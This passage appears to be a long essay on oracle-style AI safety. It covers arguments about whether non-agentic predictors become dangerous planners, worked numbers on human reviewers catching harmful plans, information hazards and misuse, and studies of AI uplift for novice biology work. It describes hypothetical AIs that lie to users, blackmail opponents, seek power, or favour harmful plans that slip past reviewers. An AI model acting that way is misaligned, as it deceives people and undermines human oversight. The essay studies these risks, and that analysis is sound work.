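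Telling the oracle to make its plans understandable can cause new problems. Yudkowsky repeats an example from a reader called Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the oracle replies that he will certainly die of it soon. The patient despairs and takes his own life, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. A system scored on the accuracy of what it tells people might give this answer, while one scored only on the outcome might tell the patient something false that leads him to a better result. The consequence-invariant training proposed for Scientist AI is meant to prevent such failures.

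### A reviewer with invented numbers

*What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a post by the LessWrong writer Raemon, paraphrases a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth about an honest oracle. Wentworth expects that if someone asked it for 100 plans to cure cancer, far fewer would be reasonable than the half or so he thinks many people imagine. In his view, most plans that would work involve acquiring power, and most ways of acquiring power are hostile to people, because specifying what people value takes a lot of information. Raemon adds that a careful researcher would have to recognise the harmful plans and might have to read a great many before reaching a good one.

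To illustrate how much a reviewer can help, suppose that 100 plans are all sure to meet a goal and that 5 of them are harmless. A plan picked at random has a 5% chance of being harmless. Now suppose a reviewer approves every harmless plan and catches 90% of the harmful ones. On average, 9.5 harmful plans get through along with the 5 harmless ones, so an approved plan has a 5 / 14.5, or about 34%, chance of being harmless.

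| Share of harmful plans the reviewer catches | Chance that an approved plan is harmless | Plans read per approval, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1 |
| 90% | 34% | 7 |
| 99% | 84% | 17 |
| 99.95% | 99% | 20 |

If a reviewer catches nine in ten harmful plans, about two-thirds of the plans they approve would still be harmful. For an approved plan to be 99% likely to be safe, the reviewer can miss only about one harmful plan in 1,900.

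The results depend heavily on the share of plans that are harmless before review. If half were harmless, about 91% of the plans approved by the reviewer who catches 90% of harmful ones would be harmless. If only one in 10,000 were harmless, that figure would be about 1%, even for the reviewer who catches 99%. Nobody has measured this share for any real oracle. The harm in this example also ranges from a wasted budget to human extinction, so these percentages don't measure the chance of a catastrophe.

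A second reviewer helps if the two make unrelated mistakes. If each catches 90% of harmful plans, together they miss one in a hundred, the same as a single reviewer who catches 99%. The second reviewer adds little if both miss the same kinds of danger.

The example also assumes that the plans don't reach the reviewer in an order that exploits the reviewer's mistakes, but Armstrong worries that they would. Suppose a plan began with the murder of three named people. An agent could start on it, but people following written instructions would probably stop after the first or second murder, and the plan would fail. An oracle that counts this failure against the plan will instead favour plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. Such a search would select for the harmful plans that the reviewer misses. Armstrong concluded that a tool would be only slightly safer than a free agent.

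### Asking for facts and asking for plans

Several readers of Armstrong's essay replied that a tool need not take people's reactions into account at all. One wrote that it would just report the plans that score highest and would have no stake in whether anyone accepted them. Whether this is right depends on what the system calculates. Suppose the highway engineer wants her region's bridges to stay open through the winter. Three systems could help her:

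- A persuader chooses the text *o* that maximises Pr(goal | she reads *o*).
- A planner chooses the plan *p* that maximises Pr(goal | she carries out *p*).
- A predictor receives a statement *y* and a context *x*, and reports Pr(*y* | *x*).

The persuader might frighten her with a lie if that kept the bridges open. The planner gains nothing from lying, because its calculation already assumes that she will follow the plan. It may propose something dreadful, but it has no reason to disguise it, so she has a better chance of noticing. Still, unlike the predictor, the planner chooses among outcomes, which is all that Bensinger's argument requires.

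Defenders of Scientist AI rely on this difference when critics say that an oracle becomes an agent as soon as people act on its answers. A powerful agent's output depends on how it expects people to respond. If it expected the engineer to do the opposite of whatever it recommended, it would recommend the opposite of what served its goal. An honest predictor would give her the same probability whether she planned to trust it, ignore it or do the reverse, unless the forecast itself would change the outcome. The defenders therefore deny that a useful oracle has to search for plans. This seems right for questions of fact, since her use of the probability doesn't mean that the system chose it for its effects.

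Yudkowsky accepts part of this. Ngo described a planner that solves problems only in imaginary situations, and Yudkowsky called it "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". It stays dangerous partly because a text that would kill its readers in the imaginary situation might also kill real readers. Somebody could also describe the real world to the planner as its next imaginary situation, and it would produce plans for the real world without any internal change.

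Yudkowsky thought it would plausibly be much easier to build a safe system if it made no plans for acting in the world and produced only mathematical proofs that a computer could check. He thought analysing data that the AI had no part in collecting would be more dangerous than mathematics but perhaps less so than designing experiments, because an experimenter has to search for actions with particular effects. He and the defenders of oracles therefore agree that some kinds of question are safer than others, but disagree about how much people could achieve with only the safer kinds.

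Yudkowsky objects that the most valuable requests to an oracle are for plans. He has in mind an act that would stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world, and he can think of no such act that requires only proofs or the analysis of existing data. That is a very demanding standard, and an answer can be valuable without meeting it. For example, a chemist can learn which of forty compounds is toxic without asking for a plan, and many scientific questions have this form.

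Even so, people will want plans. Karnofsky later wrote in *Why Would AI Aim to Defeat Humanity* (Cold Takes) that people might want assistants that find unexpected ways to reach whatever goal they set. His example is getting a great television at a great price, which might involve manipulating a seller during a negotiation. A customer could use an oracle to find out the price of each television, but would have to bargain alone.

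People can also assemble a plan from facts. The engineer could write down a thousand ways to keep the bridges open, ask the predictor how likely each one is to work, and follow the one it rates most likely. The estimates would all be honest, but her own search would favour plans that work, whether or not they are harmless. The advantage over a planner that returns a finished answer is that she can also ask how much harm each plan would do, and reject those with high predicted harm before she compares the rest.

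### Asking what a plan would do

Karnofsky suggested something similar in the discussion under Yudkowsky's reply. A program would compute a plan, print it in readable form and answer questions such as "What will be its effect on ___?" It couldn't carry out the plan itself. People would study the answers and adjust the program until the plan looked safe, then carry it out by other means. They would automate more of the process only after the program had reliably produced good plans. Karnofsky thus rejected the claim that people can't check a plan beyond their understanding. He pointed out that nobody could follow Google Maps' raw calculations, but drivers understand the route it displays.

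Yudkowsky answered that people who ask about effects mean the effects they care about, so the program must be able to identify those. Suppose it finds two ways to get his grandmother out of a burning house, and one of them destroys her music collection. A program that doesn't account for her love of music may describe the two plans as having the same result. It might also recommend a way to free up computer storage without mentioning that this would overwrite everyone's music. If it listed every effect, down to changes in its own files, the list would be too long to read. He also doubted that Google Maps was a good guide to more complex systems. The winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like, blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to see why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky suspected that the entry's makers had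 good ways to examine this, and the two did not settle the matter.

The music collection is a weaker objection when a user only wants to avoid a catastrophe, because she can start with a few broad questions instead of anticipating every loss she would regret. If she asks whether a plan would kill more than a million people within ten years, a correct answer covers plagues, wars and poisoned water even if she hasn't thought of them. It would not cover Armstrong's plan to lobotomise everyone, or deaths in the eleventh year, so she would also need to ask about injury, freedom and the more distant future. That list is still much shorter than a full account of what people value. The guardrail proposed for Scientist AI works on the same principle, using a harmful event that people define in advance.

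Suppose the reviewer in the invented example, who catches 90% of the harmful plans, also asks an honest oracle about each plan, and the answers reveal 90% of the harmful plans the reviewer would have missed. Only 1% of the harmful plans then get through, and the chance that an approved plan is harmless rises from 34% to 84%. But the oracle would have to predict the effects of plans unlike anything in its data, and it might err most often on the plans that people find hardest to judge.

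The safeguard also depends on people continuing to review the plans. After fifty good plans, a busy official may approve the next without reading it closely. Armstrong notes that a superintelligent AI is a useful resource, so the plans that score best will tend to bring people back for more advice. Yudkowsky observes that most software already acts without human approval, because human advice costs too much or adds too little. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders faster than a person could approve them.

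Human approval must add some safety, since people reject plans that look bad to them. Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 that he had thought a good deal about exactly what a person's approval of an AI's suggestion adds, but hadn't got far in stating it precisely. He therefore gives strong reasons to doubt that approval is enough, but no estimate of how much it reduces the risk.

### How hard a problem has to be

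Ngo raised another objection in the discussion under Raemon's post. He replaced "cure cancer" in Wentworth's argument with other tasks, ranging from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy, with proving the Riemann hypothesis (an unsolved problem in mathematics) and founding a billion-dollar company in between. The argument has the same structure each time, but it clearly fails for chess, because chess programs beat grandmasters without seizing power. Ngo was willing to suppose that it succeeds for taking over the galaxy. He asked why curing cancer should be grouped with the dangerous tasks rather than with chess.

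One reader answered that a task is safer the easier it is and the less it has to do with the real world. Ngo replied that this doesn't explain why the danger should start at any particular level of difficulty. Another reader argued that even a chess oracle might be dangerous if it looked for the plan most likely to win in real life. It could advise the player to ask the grandmaster about his recent trip to Madrid, to hint that the player knows about an affair and will reveal it unless the grandmaster loses. Ngo agreed that a system with wider aims and knowledge would do such tasks better, but he doubted that a system needs them to do the tasks very well. He was asking what the first AI able to do a given task would be like. He therefore doubted that a search strong enough to be useful must also be strong enough to find catastrophic plans.

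Yudkowsky thinks the ability to design a major new technology is hard to separate from the ability to outmanoeuvre humanity, because both draw on the same ability to find actions that lead to a chosen result. He compares this to training a system to drive only red cars, which produces one that could drive blue cars almost as well. Ngo replies that evolution shaped humans to seek power far more than to do science, so an AI trained for science might surpass people at research while remaining much worse than they are at taking control. Neither offered a test that would settle the disagreement.

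Chess programs are safe partly because they choose only among legal moves. Engineers can restrict some other planners in the same way. A system that only chooses the order of bridge repairs may choose a bad order, but it can't propose an engineered plague. A search for a cancer cure is much harder to restrict, because nobody knows in advance what steps the cure will require.

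## The case that the danger moves from the machine to its user

Removing an AI's goals prevents it from causing a catastrophe in pursuit of them, but people could still use its answers to cause one. This view doesn't depend on Bensinger's claim that most successful plans are dangerous, because an oracle that gave every user exactly what they asked for could still help those who want to cause a disaster.

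Stuart Armstrong's early paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, mentions destructive owners only briefly, and adds that an oracle's answers might themselves be dangerous. Yet his main argument for oracles also explains why the problem with owners is hard to avoid. If libertarians, communists, environmentalists and neo-Nazis each built an autonomous AI that they considered safe, each group would give it most of their own values, so the four machines would behave very differently. If they built oracles instead, they would all want a machine that stays confined and answers accurately. Armstrong says the difference between Hitler and Gandhi doesn't matter for a safe oracle. He expects this to make an oracle far easier to build, since nobody has to specify what people value.

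A machine that works the same way regardless of its owner's values will serve any owner. Armstrong uses "safe" to mean that the oracle won't escape or deceive anyone, and an oracle could meet that standard while helping a dictator.

### The operator's power

Bostrom also mentions misuse in his book *Superintelligence*, according to *Superintelligence 15*. The worry is greatest when only one government or company has an oracle. Armstrong's paper treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and infers that a superintelligence would be much more powerful than humans. If the machine has no goals of its own, that power goes to its operator.

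An operator could misuse an oracle without using it to build a weapon. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) points out that firms such as Google hold personal information about hundreds of millions of people. A twenty-first-century Stalin could have his security service search old emails and search-engine queries, including those his enemies wrote before he came to power, when they had no reason to be careful. Bostrom calls this an information infrastructure misuse hazard, in which a system works as specified but serves a harmful purpose. Given the same records, an oracle could estimate how likely each citizen is to join a revolt.

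A true answer could also start a war between governments that would both prefer peace. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a more dangerous Cold War. In the real Cold War, missile submarines helped keep the peace because neither side could expect to destroy the other's whole fleet before being fired on in return. If a technology had made submarines easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have survived largely unharmed. Fear of being struck first could then have pushed either side to attack. An oracle that worked out the submarines' positions from scattered data might have the same effect.

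A reliable forecast of how a rival's leaders would behave in a crisis might also be dangerous. Bostrom notes that a nuclear power can deter its rival by threatening to raise the risk of war, but only while both sides are unsure how the crisis would end.

### Types of information hazard

Bostrom classifies the risks of spreading true information partly by its form and partly by the harm it does. Five of his types matter most for an oracle, and the highway bridge can illustrate all of them.

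| Type of hazard | What creates the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific details | A drawing that gives the load on every joint |
| Idea | A general idea, even without details | The fact that losing one joint can bring down this kind of bridge |
| Attention | Emphasis on something already public | A note that one defect, among hundreds in published inspection reports, is the serious one |
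| Enemy | Information that strengthens an opponent | The same note in the hands of a hostile army |
| Development | Progress in a whole field | A method that lets anyone find the weak joint in any structure |

A developer might try to prevent data hazards by having the oracle return only probabilities, never blueprints, but this wouldn't prevent idea hazards. Bostrom observes that just showing that a nuclear bomb is possible helps others build one, because they learn that the effort can succeed. A high probability for the statement "this approach works" gives a user nearly the same assurance.

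Attention hazards weaken the argument that an oracle only repeats what is already in libraries. An attacker has to find out which of the countless ways to do harm are worth trying. Suppose he had 1,000 published ideas, only one of which would work, and needed a month to test each. He would take about 42 years on average to find it. An oracle that cut the list to ten, including the one that works, would reduce the average to less than six months, even though every idea on the list was public.

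Refusing to answer can also reveal information. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. When the guardrail proposed for Scientist AI returns "noprediction", an attacker might conclude that his approach is promising. He would learn less if the guardrail also refused many harmless questions, but that would make the oracle less useful to everyone else.

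In the 2011 paper, Bostrom catalogues these hazards without estimating how common or severe they are, or weighing them against the benefits of knowledge, so the paper alone can't establish that an oracle would do more harm than good.

### A weapon that anyone could make

Dangerous knowledge usually does limited damage because few people are both able and willing to act on it. Bostrom (2019) considers what would happen if the ability became common. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people can't put a drawn ball back. He thinks humanity has avoided a black ball so far through luck, not by being especially careful.

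Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real atomic bomb requires several kilograms of material that is very difficult to produce, but Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the researchers it forced out would have guessed at the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. Confiscating all the glass and batteries would have been close to impossible. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who simply wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

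From this he develops the vulnerable world hypothesis, according to which, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. The world also has no reliable way to solve global problems that involve vital national interests. People and states have widely varying motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves.

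Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, or over 8,000 of the world's eight billion people, but he doesn't derive the figure from data. If each of them could destroy a city, civilisation might not survive.

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know what would justify drastic political change.

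A more destructive weapon can meet this threshold even if it is harder to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear bomb, most cities would probably escape. If the same effort could produce a disease that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

An oracle could increase the number of people in the residual who can act. Bostrom estimates that halving the residual might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows, even to within a few powers of ten, how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to fall in each of the six tenfold bands from one to a million. Halving the number of capable attackers moves that number down by log₁₀ 2, or 0.3 of a band, which lowers the chance of devastation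 by 5 percentage points. An oracle that multiplied the number of capable attackers by 1,000 would move it up three bands and raise the chance by 50 points, provided the number stayed within this range. On these assumptions, keeping an oracle away from half of the people who would misuse it would help only a little.

### Discoveries that nobody asked for

Even if a guardrail recognised every request for a weapon, ordinary research might still lead to a weapon. Bostrom gives the example of early work in quantum and particle physics, which laid the foundations for the atomic bomb, though many of the physicists had entered the field for the joy of discovery. His 2019 paper compares discoveries to balls drawn from an urn, some of them joined by elastic bands, so that pulling out one drags out others.

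Scientist AI would speed up discovery. In the research cycle that Bengio and colleagues propose, the system considers several theories that fit the data and suggests experiments to help tell them apart. People carry out or simulate the experiments, add the results to the data, and start again. The system favours experiments with high information gain, meaning those likely to reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. This measure doesn't distinguish harmless facts from dangerous ones, so Bengio and colleagues add a guardrail to reject dangerous or unethical experiments.

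The guardrail would have to predict what other people might do with each result once they combined it with everything else they knew. A team that wanted only a better vaccine could run a series of harmless experiments and publish results that left any capable student one step from making a weapon. Nobody would have asked the oracle about weapons, and each answer might have added too little risk for the guardrail to block it.

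Faster research could also bring such a discovery sooner. Suppose one major invention in a thousand is a black ball. A civilisation has about a 37% chance of making its first thousand inventions without drawing one, so surviving that long wouldn't be strong evidence that the urn is safe. If the next thousand would normally take two centuries but an oracle delivered them in a decade, the chance of drawing at least one black ball in that decade would be about 63%. Each invention would be no more dangerous than before, but people would have much less time to prepare.

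Bostrom recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. An oracle that speeds up both equally has mixed effects. Suppose a weapon would arrive in 20 years and a technical defence in 26, while governments need 15 years to agree on effective controls. At the normal pace, the controls are ready before the weapon. If research goes twice as fast, the weapon arrives in year 10 and the defence in year 13. The gap shrinks from six years to three, but the controls still take until year 15, so the world faces the weapon for three years with neither controls nor a defence. An oracle would avoid this if it also helped governments agree twice as fast, or if its operators used it mainly for protective research.

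### What the designers of Scientist AI concede

Bengio and colleagues accept much of this argument. They wrote in 2025 that they designed Scientist AI to prevent accidental loss of control, and that preventing misuse would take further measures. Besides weapons design, they mention users modelling voter behaviour to suppress political opposition, or turning the system into an agent for military or economic purposes. They propose guardrails and security around the system, but stress that technical measures alone can't deal with these risks, so they also call for legislation, regulation, legal incentives and international treaties.

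Bengio and colleagues add that treaties and regulations can reduce the danger from hostile actors but can't remove it. They say humanity might therefore eventually need to build a superintelligent agent to defend itself if somebody converted a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent. Much of the appeal of an oracle was that nobody would have to build a superintelligent agent, so if misuse can create the need for one, the oracle may only postpone the problem. Bengio and colleagues would use the extra time to have Scientist AI help determine whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent.

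Governments could legally limit who may use an oracle, much as Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service so that ordinary buyers wouldn't own the machines. Fewer people in the apocalyptic residual would have access to oracles, but the remaining operators would have more power over everyone else.

Bostrom's more general remedy for weapons that anyone can make has the same drawback. He describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears cameras and microphones around their neck, AI analyses the recordings, and officers respond to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of global output. This might stop a lone bomb-maker, but it would also be useful to the modern Stalin of his earlier paper. Bostrom says almost nothing about such downsides, and warns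 readers not to infer that he thinks they are minor.

### Whether such knowledge exists, and whom it would help

The best reply to this case is that nature may offer no easy way to cause mass destruction, and then a truthful oracle couldn't reveal one. As far as anyone knows, there is no easy way to build an atomic bomb, and no amount of intelligence would change the physics. In 2019 Bostrom counted nine states with nuclear weapons, and no non-state group was believed ever to have had any, although the basic principle had been public for decades. The difficulty of producing fissile material, together with treaties and other efforts against proliferation, has kept the number small. Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

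Dangerous knowledge might help defenders as much as attackers. Bostrom acknowledges that research that could make diseases more dangerous also improves treatments and our understanding of people's vulnerabilities. Defenders also have far more people and money, since nearly everyone outside the apocalyptic residual has an interest in stopping it.

An oracle could also prevent accidents. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of its ingredients would not contribute to the explosion. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom uses the error to show how a technology with a hidden risk could devastate civilisation even if nobody intended it. An accurate oracle might have caught the mistake.

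There is also a general argument for openness. Bostrom notes that ignorance has its own dangers, often greater than those of knowledge, and that policies to restrict information have often served special interests. He cites Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that a country open about its research in peacetime does better even in military strength, whether or not its rivals are open too. These are good reasons to expect the average true answer to do more good than harm, but they are less reassuring about an oracle that answers millions of questions if a single answer could devastate civilisation.

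The same information also doesn't always help defenders as much as attackers. A saboteur who learns about a weak joint can attack the same night, whereas the repair may take months. Defenders who ask an oracle for their worst weaknesses also create a list that attackers would want. Bostrom thinks there may be no adequate protection against nuclear weapons, and that destruction could keep its advantage over defence however far technology advances. The reply is therefore stronger for threats such as software flaws, which a company can fix and send its customers the correction for within days, than for threats such as nuclear weapons, because nobody can rebuild every city to withstand a nuclear bomb.

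## Is information enough? Evidence from biology and chemistry

An oracle can tell somebody how to make a weapon, but it can't make the weapon for them. An honest answer to a would-be mass murderer may do little damage if making the weapon is the hard part, but could provide most of what they lack if most attackers would fail because they don't know what to do. Researchers have studied this mainly in biology, where they measure uplift, meaning how much an AI raises a person's chance of completing a task compared with using the tools they would otherwise have.

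Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long path. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she explains that an attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. She adds that testing the whole path is very hard, so researchers study parts of it. At most, their studies show whether an AI helps people with some of the steps toward a weapon, which might kill a handful of people or millions. None of the studies measures the risk of human extinction.

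### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the largest trial of whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests. The models gave advice and the participants did all the laboratory work themselves, so the trial is a fair test of how much an oracle of that period could help a beginner.

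The trial had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together they resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial doesn't cause disease. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked but couldn't ask anybody for help. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

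The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

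The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, that difference was significant (79.7% versus 62.5%). AI users also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 smaller steps within the work, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step.

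Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 beginners in 100 would succeed at a task using the internet, about 14 would with AI, with a plausible range of 7 to 26. They estimated about an 85% chance that AI helps at all. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because the researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance.

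The result surprised people who follow the subject. In a survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. In a commentary published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's researchers writes that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the result.

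### What the trial leaves open

The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect at such low success rates. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. At the rate they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If two more people in the AI group had completed the tasks, that group would have been ahead, at 7.8% against 6.6%. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, describes the results in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* as a positive trend that falls short of statistical significance. The main result therefore rules out a very large benefit from the models of that summer, but it doesn't show that they gave none.

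The trial may also overstate or understate what an attacker could do. The participants were given an equipped and stocked laboratory, and they never had to combine the tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to set up the laboratory first. But he could study at home, ask other people and keep trying for years, while the participants had about 150 hours and were not allowed to do homework.

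The trial also doesn't show what well-trained users could achieve. All participants received four hours of general training in using language models before they were assigned to groups, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine. People who used the models more were no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone doesn't seem to help. Someone who knew which questions to ask and how to check the answers might still get much more from the same models.

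The biggest gap concerns later models. According to METR, developers released four new frontier models during the trial. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out whether people had failed because of poor manual skill or bad advice. They looked closely at one step that participants did entirely on a computer, choosing the right pieces of DNA to join.

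Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of the 60 AI users who requested materials for this task finally used a combination of pieces and a method that could have worked. Twelve completed the task, so the success rate at the manual stage could be as high as 12 in 29, or 41%. The original analysis implied a rate of 12 in 56, or 21%, so the difficulty seemed to lie in the manual work. That analysis counted all 56 users who had asked for the correct pieces, but many of them had also asked for wrong pieces and then used those.

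If all 60 had received correct advice and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose the right pieces may also have been better at lab work. Those who succeeded would still have had to grow the cells and produce the virus. But some failures that seemed to come from a lack of skill were due to missing correct answers, which a better oracle could supply. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle badly worded questions better.

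The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reached more worrying conclusions in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts using AI are almost five times more likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus than those using only the internet. It also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that models are better than PhD-level experts at working out why an experiment has failed. These findings don't contradict the trial, because a person with a workable plan still has to carry it out, and the success of some novices with a model doesn't show how many would have failed without one.

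A second large trial, with 2026 models and better-trained users, would settle more than further analysis of the first. METR's commentary recommends running about two a year. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, so finding people who can run such a study is a bigger obstacle than money. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues were still working with records from the summer of 2025, and could only suggest that trials of newer models might find more uplift.

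A larger effect on novices wouldn't raise the risk of an outbreak in the same proportion. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* estimated that if a future trial found that AI multiplied novices' success by five, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would double. This is an opinion about a hypothetical trial, but it fits Guerra's point that laboratory skill is only part of what an attacker needs.

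### Tests of expert knowledge

Models look far more capable on tests of knowledge. The best-known is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, it has 322 questions, and three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took. The latest models score between 55% and 61% without any human help. The experts' score seems low partly because of the format. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the correct ones, so a random guess has at most a one-in-sixteen chance of being right.

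The test excludes explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that the test measures knowledge relevant to the risk, not whether someone could misuse biology from beginning to end.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology tests to novices with and without AI. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy took the written tests, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one computing task each. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet but no AI and 27.7% with AI, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, while experts scored 31.0%.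 On a molecular biology test, experts scored 32.5%, higher than the 25.3% for novices with AI.

Across all the tests, AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. This is far more than anything Hong and colleagues found at the laboratory bench. Zhang and colleagues summarise the result as a 4.16-fold improvement, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the figure, but it is a ratio of odds.

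AI made no clear difference on one long virology problem, where novices scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. Some models also refused to answer, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the comparison less reliable. If Zhang and colleagues are right, much of a model's value to a beginner is in finding the right source among many. This is the attention hazard Bostrom described, in which an answer is dangerous because it singles out something already public.

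Some newer tests require a model to do work as well as answer questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026) sets tasks that combine biology with programming, and lets the model use software tools. The leading models matched or exceeded human experts. In one demonstration, a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then joined pieces of DNA. Robots like this could replace some of the manual skill that the novices lacked. The model acted as an agent, but an oracle could write the same instructions for a person to load into the machine. An attacker would still need the robot, the supplies and a way to check the product.

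### Why high scores don't carry over to the laboratory

The experts who write test questions have already decided which details matter and put them in the right technical terms. A beginner with a cloudy flask may not know whether the cloudiness matters or how to describe it. Beginners also often miss wrong answers that an expert could spot. Joe Torres, one of the trial's researchers, told the *Hindustan Times* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

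The tests by Zhang and colleagues show that users can perform much worse than a model even when the task involves no manual work. On most of the tests, the best model working alone scored higher than novices who could consult several models. On the molecular biology test, for example, the model scored 49.2% and the novices 25.3%. Most participants tried to verify the models' answers, but a person who knows less than the model may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

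A more accurate oracle would make fewer mistakes that novices would fail to notice. It could also help them ask better questions, if its makers allowed it to offer advice. Novices would find it harder to use a system that only returns the probability of a statement, such as the predictor in Scientist AI, because they would have to think of the right statement first. This difficulty protects against novices much more than against experts, who know what to ask.

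The rest of the difference comes from the lab work itself. In the trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A video shows how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like, which text conveys poorly.

### Skill that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in words. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares laboratory biology to plumbing and surgery. People learn it by watching someone experienced and failing many times under that person's guidance. If a lack of tacit knowledge stops most attackers, an oracle can describe every step correctly and still be of little use to them.

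The researcher Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley collected an oral history of the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says many people see how much of the equipment is on sale for ordinary purposes and wrongly conclude that the weapons must be easy to make. She thinks this mistake comes partly from treating biological weapons like nuclear ones, where materials are the main obstacle.

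The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of a group that had the motive, the money and the scientists. It attempted several biological attacks in the early 1990s, but none is known to have killed anyone. Its chemical weapons were deadlier. In March 1995 its members released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The attack was terrible, but its death toll was tiny compared with those of the catastrophes that worry writers on oracle AI.

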